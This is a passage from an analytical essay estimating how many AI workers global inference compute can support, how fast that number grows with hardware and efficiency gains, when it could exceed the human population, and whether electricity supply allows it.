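OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's size, but Epoch AI guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by this range gives about 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

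It made a second estimate from traffic. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages per day in June 2025, and growth at the previous year's rate would have brought that to about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another quarter for developers who use the models directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens per day. Combining the chip and traffic estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

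The same chips give very different numbers of workers under each method:

| Method | Needed per worker | AI workers | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens per day | 80 million | 170 |
| Timed tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens per day | 2.4 to 24 million | 5 to 50 |
| Brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 0.2 |

Epoch AI combined the estimates based on thinking speed and timed tasks to get a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from timed tasks, so the thinking-speed estimate seems to have mainly affected the upper end of the interval.

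Seven million workers would be about 15 per H100-equivalent. At the low end of the interval, each worker would need slightly more than one chip, and at the high end, over 600 workers would share one. These figures apply only to tasks GPT-5 could already do. Epoch AI says OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks the model could not do, however much computing it used.

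Denain and colleagues give some inconsistent figures. Their abstract gives "tens of millions" of workers, while the main text gives 7 million. They also describe a 500-fold difference from the brain method's result of 100,000, but 7 million is only 70 times that. A count of about 50 million would fit both the abstract and the 500-fold difference, so those two figures may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

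The brain and token methods give different estimates mostly because language models do so little arithmetic per word. At the thinking speed Epoch AI uses, GPT-5 would need about 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, at least 200 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Language models may be more efficient at this kind of work. They also do less than a brain, which controls a body and keeps learning from experience.

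The uncertainty about how much computing the brain does is large enough to account for the whole disagreement. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's chips could run over 10 million workers; at 10¹⁷, about 1,000; and at 10²¹, not even one.

Epoch AI's later figure of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI would raise the median from 7 million to about 11 million if everything else stayed the same.

### Nights, weekends and speed

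A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, while chips can run for all 168. Forecasters have to count this advantage exactly once.

Epoch AI's token methods already include most of the gain from AI working longer hours than people, because they divide 24 hours of output by the tokens for an eight-hour day. The brain method does not, because it divides one rate by another, which gives the number of brains running at any moment. Over three eight-hour shifts, those brains would do the work of about 350,000 people. This more consistent comparison reduces the gap between the brain method and the 7 million estimate from 70-fold to about 20-fold. Including weekend work would raise both estimates by another 40%.

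However, chips are not busy around the clock, and the 2026 essay on digital employees assumes that commercial services use only half their peak capacity. It defines a digital employee as an agent that produces 100 tokens per second for 40 hours per week. That is 2.9 million tokens per eight-hour day, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for timed tasks.

The essay counts 3.6 million chips worldwide and estimates that they could support 6.8 million such employees, or about two per chip. Epoch AI's similar total of 7 million is a coincidence, because it covers only OpenAI's inference chips, at 15 workers per chip. Much of the difference per chip comes from working hours. If agents used the essay's chips all week in shifts, its total would rise 4.2-fold to about 28 million, or eight per chip.

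Another weakness of its definition is that 100 tokens per second is how fast leading agents produce output, not how many tokens the work requires. The essay says these agents can be 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at writing code or documents, but no faster than a person at operating desktop software. Its 6.8 million is therefore a count of running agents, and the number of AI workers could be much higher for some tasks.

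Speed can also lead to double counting. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together, they would think as many words as 50 million people. Multiplying by speed is correct here because the forecast starts from the number of copies. A total token count already includes speed, so multiplying it by speed would count speed twice.

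Davidson listed three advantages of AI workers over people: they do not need sleep or leisure (a factor of three), are better motivated (a factor of two) and think faster (a factor of ten). The November 2024 essay kept only the factor for sleep and leisure. It left out speed to avoid counting it twice, and it left out motivation because early AGIs might waste time in ways that people do not.

Speed still matters for projects whose steps must be done in order. If such a project takes one person 50 working days, a copy that works 50 times as fast could finish it in one day, while 50 copies at human speed might take nearly 50 days.

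### What agents use on long tasks

Agents read far more than they write, which can greatly reduce the number of workers a chip supports. *Compute as People* cites a paper in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens on average, or 58 input tokens for each output token.

How much computing the input takes depends on how much of it the operator can cache. Because of caching, the essay on digital employees treats input as taking almost no computing. If the operator caches 99% of the input in the quoted paper, the chips process about 0.6 new input tokens per output token. They process almost 12 if the operator caches 80%, the share Epoch AI assumes for coding.

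Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI counts only the arithmetic for output tokens. In the 80% case, including new input would multiply the arithmetic per output token by about 13. If the figures for timed tasks also leave out input, as Epoch AI's use of output prices suggests, including it could reduce the estimate of 7 million workers to about half a million, just inside the 90% interval.

Figures from Apple and Meta can be roughly compared with the 800,000 to 8 million tokens estimated for a day of timed tasks. Epoch AI calculates that Apple's reported daily limit would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's more expensive models. That is within the range, and Meta's average of about 1 million per employee is near the bottom of it.

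Taken literally, the lower end of that range would mean that Meta had added more than one AI worker per employee, which is hard to believe. Many of the tokens presumably go to unused drafts, failed attempts, and small jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), calculates the number of agents from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye conclude that hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the most capable models as 33 to 171 million agents running at once.

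If these agents ran all week, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Converting those hours into AI workers also requires knowing how much an agent gets done in an hour, which depends on the task and how often the agent fails.

For now, the most defensible figure for one AI worker is 800,000 to 8 million output tokens per day, at least for software tasks within a model's ability. In late 2026, the world's chips could produce roughly 270 million tokens per second for long requests, enough for 3 to 29 million AI workers at that rate. For short requests, they could support 120 million to 1.2 billion, but few jobs consist entirely of short requests.

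## How fast the number of AI workers can grow

The number of AI workers that the world's chips could run changes as companies install more chips, as developers get the same quality of output from less computing, and as models use more or fewer tokens for a piece of work. Because the number is inference capacity divided by tokens per worker, the yearly growth factors multiply:

**growth in AI workers = growth in hardware × growth in efficiency ÷ growth in tokens per task**

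Growth in hardware is the increase in how much the installed chips can produce when running one fixed model. Growth in efficiency is the reduction in computing needed per token for a model of fixed ability. The last term must compare tasks that take a person the same amount of time, because a model that uses ten times as many tokens on a task ten times as long needs no more computing per worker.

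Suppose hardware triples in a year, efficiency doubles, and models use 50% more tokens for the same task. The number of AI workers would then quadruple (3 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4). At that annual rate, ten million AI workers would become 2.6 billion in four years, compared with 160 million if the number doubled each year.

### Growth in hardware

Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold per year, based on two trends. The total arithmetic speed of AI chips is growing 3.4-fold per year, and their total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold. Where bandwidth is the limit, output could grow by up to 4.1-fold per year for a while. But if bandwidth keeps growing faster, arithmetic eventually becomes the limit everywhere, so in the long run output grows at the slower rate. Epoch AI found hardly any difference between short and long requests when it modelled them, so it uses 3.4-fold for both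 and projects that rate to 2032.

Past growth supports a rate slightly above threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives 3.3-fold annual growth in total computing since 2022, and the total tripled in 2025. But there are signs of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that 2.7 times as much computing was installed in 2025 as in 2024. If installations keep growing at that rate and few chips retire, growth in the total must also settle at 2.7-fold, because recent additions will soon make up most of the total. After tripling in 2025, the total would grow 2.8-fold in 2026 and 2.7-fold in 2027. The latest yearly figure, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, is 2.6-fold.

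Even this pace is slightly faster than AI 2027 forecast in 2025. Its figures imply about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, and at recent growth rates the world would reach that total a few months earlier.

Li's 4.6-fold figure for the capacity to run AI agents is much higher because Epoch AI's index includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and the newest systems have greatly improved memory and links. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that a 72-chip GB300 rack can run 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, about 20 times as many as Nvidia's older H200. Nvidia claims that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much per megawatt as the H200 with one large model and up to 80 times as much with another. It claims a further increase of up to 30 times for its next rack, Vera Rubin.

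Jumps of this size are unlikely every year. The H200 systems in NVIDIA's comparison link eight chips and the GB300 racks link 72, and linking more chips especially helps very large models. The 30-fold claim for Vera Rubin applies when each user gets 160 tokens per second, a speed at which the older racks presumably perform poorly. The more ordinary step from GB200 to GB300 raised a rack's 4-bit arithmetic speed by 50% and its memory capacity by about as much, but left its bandwidth unchanged.

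The AI capacity available to customers could grow faster than the world's total AI computing for a few years, as AI labs use a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. But the labs' combined share can grow only three- to fivefold before it reaches 100%.

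### Limits on hardware growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing, investment, chip supply and energy could all stay on trend until 2030. It says the most likely causes of a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

Chip manufacturing depends on very few companies. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest. TSMC makes the main chips for all three. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the component Li and Bye base their forecast on. New plants take years to build, so output over the next two years depends mostly on plants that already exist or are under construction.

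Supply is still rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, especially when a new design is entering production, but better designs let computing power grow faster than the number of chips produced. After about 2028, manufacturers will have had time to build new plants, and growth will depend on whether anyone will pay for them and for the electricity.

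The 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder reported in January needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Chips do more computing per watt every year, but power demand is still growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold per year. Each watt therefore delivered about a third more computing each year. At that rate, 3.4-fold growth in computing requires 2.55-fold growth in power.

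Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's figures, which gives a rough price of $32 billion per gigawatt. The table below applies that price to two paths that start from 10 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. In the first, computing grows 3.4-fold per year. In the second, spending starts at the same level in 2026 but then grows 1.6-fold per year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is also growth of about 1.6-fold per year.

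| Year | Power, if computing grows 3.4-fold | Spending needed that year | Power, if spending grows 1.6-fold | Resulting growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 GW | $0.5 trillion | 26 GW | 3.4-fold |
| 2027 | 65 GW | $1.3 trillion | 50 GW | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 166 GW | $3.2 trillion | 90 GW | 2.4-fold |
| 2029 | 423 GW | $8.2 trillion | 154 GW | 2.3-fold |
| 2030 | 1,080 GW | $21 trillion | 255 GW | 2.2-fold |

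The spending for 2026 is realistic. Epoch AI reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share. That is about $430 billion per year in the United States alone. Sustaining 3.4-fold growth through 2030 is much less plausible, because by then it would require roughly 30% of the electricity that the world now generates and annual spending equal to two thirds of US GDP. Growth seems likely to fall below this rate around 2028, when sustaining it would cost about a tenth of US GDP, unless AI has made the economy much larger or chips have become far more efficient by then.

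Even the slower path requires 255 gigawatts, about half of what US power stations now generate on average, and over $3 trillion of spending in 2030. If investors lose confidence and spending stays at $0.5 trillion per year, computing capacity still grows 2.1-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold in 2028, because the existing stock is small compared with what that money buys.

These projections are somewhat too high because they leave out the cost of replacing old chips. But they measure arithmetic, and tokens per watt have recently improved much faster than arithmetic per watt. If that continues, inference capacity could grow faster than the table shows on the same budget.

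### The claim of 25-fold growth

The best-known estimate of growth in AI workers is much higher than any of these hardware rates. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold per year. The estimate is higher because it multiplies 2.5-fold growth in the computing available for inference by a tenfold gain in efficiency.

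The tenfold figure comes mainly from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022. By March 2025, a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost around $0.04. That is a 500-fold fall in about 27 months, or about 15-fold per year, which Forethought rounds to ten.

A theoretical argument gives a similar number. The computing used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold per year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance threefold per year. Together, these increase "effective" training compute more than tenfold per year. If each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability, that cost should also fall about tenfold per year.

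MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold growth per year conservative because developers could use the gains to make AI workers smarter as well as more numerous. They add that improvements after the main training run could contribute another threefold gain, raising the rate to 75-fold. Over the next decade they expect slower growth, about 12-fold per year, or 50-fold if AI systems speed up research on their own software. These forecasts multiply training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute, so they measure total research effort rather than the number of workers.

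Their hardware factor has been slightly too low so far, since total computing power tripled in 2025, but it looks about right as an average to 2030.

The efficiency factor is more doubtful, partly because it overlaps with the hardware factor. Prices fall when models need less computing, but also when chips become cheaper and when competition reduces profit margins. Cheaper chips already help companies install 2.5 times as much computing each year, so multiplying that by the full fall in prices counts the cheaper chips twice. Lower margins do not produce any extra tokens.

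The theoretical argument also assumes the most favourable trade-off between training and inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. On that estimate, tenfold growth in training compute would cut the compute needed for inference by a factor of between 3 and 10. Developers also have to choose between using extra training compute to make inference more efficient and using it to build more capable models.

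### What prices show about efficiency

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They combined benchmark results from Epoch AI with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark by the price per token, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens does not look cheap if it uses very many of them.

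They then fitted an equation of this form for each benchmark:

**log(price) = a + b × score + c × time**

The score is on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price for models with equal scores. The main results leave out any model that was worse than an earlier one on both price and score. To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in chip prices, about 30% per year.

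| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Open models only | Open models, adjusted for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | too few models | too few models |

That leaves better algorithms to explain a roughly threefold fall in price per year. The software result is the most relevant to AI workers but also the weakest. It rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a slight rise in price to a 32-fold fall. The threefold figure also depends on looking only at the models with the best combination of price and score. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold per year, less than chip prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers design many models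 for other goals, such as speed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the science-question result of 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) as its best measure of progress and gives it half the weight in a pooled estimate. Multiplying that result by 3.4-fold hardware growth gives 11-fold growth in AI workers of fixed ability. The interval gives a range of 5-fold to 23-fold, so even the top is slightly below 25-fold. These figures don't need to be divided by growth in tokens per task, because the price of running a whole benchmark already includes that growth.

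Other estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed performance milestone falls 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the milestone. In September 2026, it put the overall fall in AI's price at 13-fold per year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list price per token at constant quality fell only about 40% per year from January 2025 to July 2026. This is a 1.7-fold fall per year, or 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold with other statistical methods.

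Much of this disagreement comes from which models the estimates cover. The 13-fold figure is based on the cheapest combination of model and reasoning time that reaches each level of performance. Zhu's main index covers hundreds of models and weights every price listing equally, regardless of use. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, Zhu's method gives a sevenfold yearly fall without weights and a 21-fold fall when models with more traffic count more. Customers in that marketplace evidently moved to the models that were improving fastest.

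Prices also seem to fall fastest for new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year for models in the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Zhu tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed standard and found that it fell about 1.6-fold per year for a middling standard and 2.3-fold for a higher one. If this pattern holds, the number of AI workers at a new level of ability would grow very quickly at first, then more slowly as the easy savings run out.

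Progress has also been uneven over time. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, because several good, cheap models entered the market in each of those months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A chip shortage could explain this even if efficiency gains did not slow, since sellers have little reason to cut prices when they cannot meet demand. Seven months is also too short to establish a new trend.

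Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task fell. The models' token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the series covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate. The result is therefore not evidence for or against that estimate. For now, threefold is the most useful figure for the growth formula because it is the only figure here that separates computing from prices, but it could easily be off by a factor of two.

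### Why the best models keep getting dearer to run

The price of the best available performance has been rising, even as the price of any given ability falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold each year. Both trends can occur if each improvement takes much more computing than the last. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the cost of setting the record rises tenfold. The estimate rests on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark, which explains part of the wide range.

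Some of what looks like technical progress is higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the GPQA Diamond benchmark fixed, scores improved about half as fast. Spending mattered much less for scores in mathematics and software. The researchers suggest that those scores gained more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and does not directly raise the cost of running it.

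Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing, has pointed out that forecasts that AI will complete longer and longer tasks usually leave out what the work costs. Over seven years, the number of weights in leading models grew 4,000-fold (3.3-fold per year), and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold (5.2-fold per year).

However, most of that growth in tokens went into longer tasks. In the same period, models went from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing ones that take a few hours. If that means from about three seconds to three hours, tasks became 3,600 times longer, and the tokens needed per hour of human work rose only about 28-fold, or 1.6-fold per year. Other readings of "a few" give 1.4-fold to 1.8-fold per year. The growth formula should use this yearly increase in tokens per hour of human work.

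Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument about cost. Leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of their ability, which they complete half the time, and this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of what GPT-5 costs on timed software tasks. It applies only to tasks at that limit, and timed tasks are tidier than most real work. Still, it is good evidence that bills are rising mostly because each task involves more work.

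Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long the extra cost of new abilities lasts. Developers pay for training once, but inference costs money every time the model does the task. Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely because the model learns to make good use of longer outputs, so users pay extra each time they use the new ability.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this argument. Harder tasks often require more steps, and more reinforcement learning does not seem to let a model do more of those steps in each pass. When a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, paying for the extra reasoning is often more efficient than paying for more training. But Epoch AI objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since OpenAI's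 first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

Price data suggest that the extra cost of reasoning is temporary for any particular ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold per year, even when they included the tokens used for reasoning. But developers keep releasing models with new abilities that are expensive again, so someone who always wants the best model may never pay less.

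### Why savings do not carry over to a new model

Many of the savings at a fixed level of ability depend on already having a better model. Once a large model can do a job, developers can use its outputs to train a smaller model to do it, which is called distillation. They can also train a small model on far more data than usual for its size. Distillation cannot produce an ability that no model has yet, and a small model may be unable to reach a new level however much data it gets. The first model to reach that level is therefore usually a large one that reasons at length.

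Some savings carry over to new models, because better ways of batching requests, storing context or predicting several tokens at once make almost any model cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold gain combines savings from these methods and from distillation, and their data do not show how much comes from each.

Suppose the world's chips can run 10 million AI workers that use this year's best model. With 11-fold growth at fixed ability, the world's chips could run 110 million workers of the same quality next year. But if next year's best model needs four times as much computing per hour of work, and total computing grows 3.4-fold, they could run only 8.5 million workers that use it (10 million × 3.4 ÷ 4). A fourfold rise is near the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range after adjusting for cheaper chips. At the top of the range, the number would fall to 1.3 million. Their range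 is based on the cost of running benchmarks, however, and overstates the rise per hour of work if Redwood Research is right.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the job. An insurer whose claims a current model already handles well has no reason to pay for a better one, so it would benefit from the full fall in cost. A software company may want the best model because a small improvement saves its engineers a lot of time. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to divide the market this way, with the largest models reserved for the most valuable work and everyday users on smaller ones. Forethought observes that practical applications tend to use models close to the frontier, which suggests that users have so far used much of the gain to get better AI workers instead of more of them.

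### Slow, middle and fast growth

These rates are for the next two years or so:

| | Hardware | Efficiency | Tokens per task | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | about 2-fold per year |
| Middle | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | about 5-fold per year |
| Fast | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 | about 11-fold per year |

In the slow case, investment stops growing, efficiency improves at the lowest rate in the range for open models, and models keep using more tokens for the same work. Always using the best models would lead to similar growth in the number of AI workers, even without an investment slump. If an hour of frontier work always costs about 3% of a human wage, the number of AI workers can grow only as fast as the dollar value of the chips. With computing growing 2.7-fold per year and chip prices falling by 30%, that value grows about 1.9-fold per year.

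The middle case assumes that installations grow at their 2025 rate, efficiency improves at its central estimate, and users put part of the efficiency gain into longer reasoning. This could happen if some employers keep upgrading while others stay with what already works. This case seems the most likely of the three, but the efficiency estimate is uncertain enough that growth anywhere from threefold to eightfold would be unsurprising.

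Fast growth requires hardware to stay on Epoch AI's trend and users to accept a fixed level of ability. Such growth is plausible for routine jobs that models can already do, at least until new data centres become too expensive around 2028. If hardware growth then slows to 2.4-fold, the fast rate falls to about eightfold, and it would fall further if the savings at an old level of ability run out.

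For the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold in a year, efficiency would have to improve sevenfold on top of the fast hardware rate, slightly more than the upper end of Gundlach and colleagues' interval. This would most plausibly happen if AI systems did much of the efficiency research themselves. For such progress to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance of this, based on past gains in several kinds of software. But human researchers made those gains with growing amounts of computing power for experiments, so the gains are weak evidence of what many more AI researchers could achieve with a limited supply of chips.

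## Dates at which AI workers could outnumber people

A date takes three numbers: how many AI workers the world's chips can run now, how fast that number grows, and how many people there are. If growth is constant,

**years to parity = log(people ÷ AI workers now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

where parity means one AI worker for each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

The cases below start from Epoch AI's capacity estimates for the end of 2025, which cover Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6. The light case assumes short requests and 240,000 tokens per workday, which matches human thinking speed. The middle case assumes 25,000-token inputs and 800,000 tokens per workday, and the heavy case assumes 128,000-token inputs and 8 million tokens per workday. Those last two daily totals are the ends of the range that Denain and colleagues took from timed software tasks. Capacity grows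 3.4-fold per year in every case, and nothing else changes.

| Case | Tokens per second | Tokens per worker per day | AI workers, end of 2025 | Pass 1 billion knowledge workers | Pass 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 billion | 240,000 | 7.2 billion | before 2026 | February 2026 |
| Middle | 6 billion | 800,000 | 650 million | May 2026 | January 2028 |
| Heavy | 500 million | 8 million | 5.4 million | April 2030 | December 2031 |

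In the middle case, six billion tokens per second is 518 trillion per day, enough for 648 million AI workers. The world's population is 12.8 times that number, and capacity takes 2.1 years to grow by that factor.

According to the light case, AI workers outnumbered people last February. This case measures only the amount of text produced, counting every 240,000 tokens from Kimi K2.6 as a day of human work, whether or not they are useful to an employer. Kimi K2.6 cannot do most jobs, and the light case assumes short requests, although most jobs involve long tasks.

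The middle case is less extreme but still generous, because it combines the low end of the range for timed tasks with inputs too short for a long working session. At the long-session capacity of 500 million tokens per second, and with each worker using 800,000 tokens per day, there would be 54 million AI workers at the end of 2025 and parity with people in February 2030. Across the whole range for timed tasks, parity at long-session capacity falls between early 2030 and the end of 2031. If hardware keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, those dates are better supported than 2028 for work that resembles a job.

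Some evidence suggests that the heavy case assumes too many tokens. In the study of agents that *Compute as People* quotes, an eight-hour run on AI research tasks used an average of 499,000 output tokens. If that were a full day's work, the chips could have run 87 million workers in long sessions at the end of 2025, and parity would come in autumn 2029. But an agent may not achieve as much in eight hours as a person does.

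### What moves the dates

If computing grows 3.4-fold a year, each doubling of the computing needed per worker delays parity by about seven months. A model that needs ten times as much computing to run as Kimi K2.6 would delay parity by almost two years, to the end of 2029 in the middle case and late 2033 in the heavy case.

The earlier corrections for other chips, installation delays, training and more expensive closed models together cut capacity to about a fifth, which delays parity by 16 months. Counting the chips' weekend output raises the number of AI workers by 40% and brings parity forward by three months.

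Revisions to the token estimate can be much larger than that. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 essay by an engineer, originally assumed 140 million tokens for an eight-hour workday. A reader pointed out SemiAnalysis's records of Claude Opus 4.7 doing analysts' work, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Eight hours of this work seemed to cost $7 to $30, or very roughly 7 to 30 million tokens, and the essay cut its estimate to about 10 million. At 3.4-fold annual growth, a fourteenfold revision moves the projected date by more than two years.

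The essay's totals include input tokens, most of them cached, so they are not comparable with the heavy case's 8 million output tokens. If agents read 58 tokens for each one they write, as in the study that *Compute as People* quotes, only about 170,000 of every 10 million tokens are output. This is further evidence that the heavy case assumes too many tokens for analysts' work, though such work may be among the easiest to automate.

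The growth rate matters most when the target is far away:

| Yearly growth in AI workers | Middle case | Heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | September 2029 | August 2036 |
| 3.4-fold | January 2028 | December 2031 |
| 5-fold | August 2027 | July 2030 |
| 11-fold | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| 3.4-fold until 2028, then 1.5-fold | April 2028 | January 2040 |

The 2-fold, 5-fold and 11-fold rates are the slow, middle and fast rates from the previous section, which combine hardware with software efficiency. They are estimates for the next two years or so, but the heavy case extends the slow rate over a decade. The months are calculated directly from the formula and are far more precise than the inputs.

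The slowdown in the last row hardly affects the middle case, which is nearly at parity by the start of 2028. In the heavy case, the chips could run only 62 million workers by then. Reaching parity would require a further 133-fold increase, which takes 12 years at 1.5-fold annual growth. A forecaster who is confident about everything up to 2028 could still be wrong by eight years about the date of parity.

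Growth could plausibly slow at about that time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects AI chips to take up so much of the world's advanced chip production after 2027 that their output could grow only about 1.25-fold per year, down from 1.65-fold. With chips improving 1.35-fold per year, annual production of computing power would grow about 1.7-fold per year. If total computing power grew at that rate from 2028, the heavy case would reach parity in 2037. Parity is more likely to come somewhat earlier, because growth in the total would take a few years to slow to that rate.

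### Whether there is enough electricity

A count of AI workers is only realistic if there is enough power to run them. AI 2027 puts the peak power use of one Nvidia B200 at 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other data-centre equipment. At that rate, a rack of 72 would draw about 122 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's 48,000 racks would draw 5.9 gigawatts. This assumes that a GB300 uses as much power as a B200, although it probably uses more. The Decoder's figures of 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents give a similar result. They work out to 670 watts per H100-equivalent, and the racks make up 40% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so the racks would draw about 5.3 gigawatts.

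The world uses about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity per year, an average of 3,650 gigawatts. At the efficiency of the end of 2025, 8.3 billion AI workers would need the following:

| Case | Power per worker | Power for 8.3 billion | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.8 watts | 7 gigawatts | 0.2% |
| Middle | 9 watts | 75 gigawatts | 2% |
| Heavy | 1,090 watts | 9,000 gigawatts | 250% |

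Electricity is not an obstacle in the light case. In the middle case, efficiency gains would cut the requirement to about 41 gigawatts by January 2028, if computing per watt keeps rising by a third every year. AI 2027 expects all AI data centres to draw about 60 gigawatts by then, so the middle case is feasible but would use most of that power.

The heavy case would need two and a half times as much power as the world generates. Even with six years of gains at the same rate, it would need 1,600 gigawatts at the end of 2031, or 44% of what the world generates today. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* assumes that world generation can grow by 1,000 terawatt-hours per year and gives 1,500 as the largest increase so far. At 1,000 per year, there would be enough power for the heavy case around the end of 2033 if every new power station in the world served AI. December 2031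 is therefore too early unless software efficiency also improves.

Two other estimates support the conclusion that AI workers could not match the number of people at present efficiency if each worker needs this much computing. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* allows 650 watts for each digital employee. At that rate, 8.3 billion of them, one for each person, would need 5,400 gigawatts, about one and a half times the world's electricity supply.

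The engineer's essay estimates electricity use from what customers pay. Its central values are about 12 million tokens per worker per workday at $1.40 per million, or $17. It assumes that running the model costs 60% of that and that electricity is 12% of the running cost, or $1.20. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 20 kilowatt-hours a day, so a billion AI workers would use 5,000 terawatt-hours over 250 working days. At the same rate, 8.3 billion would use about 42,000, or 1.3 times the world's electricity use. The shares are guesses with wide ranges, but the method uses neither the number of chips nor their rated power, so the rough agreement is reassuring.

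For AI to do half of the world's labour by 2030, the essay's model requires 11,000 terawatt-hours of electricity at 15 million tokens per workday, but four years of growth in generation would supply only 4,000. The essay concludes that average use would have to stay around 10 million tokens per workday, but its own figures put the limit closer to 5.5 million (15 × 4,000 ÷ 11,000).

The heavy case needs about 25 times as many workers per watt to run on a tenth of today's electricity. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year at a fixed level of ability, and chips also kept improving, that would take little more than two years. If users keep using those gains to run better models, as they mostly have so far, power will limit the number of AI workers well before it reaches 8.3 billion.

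### Estimates for a single company

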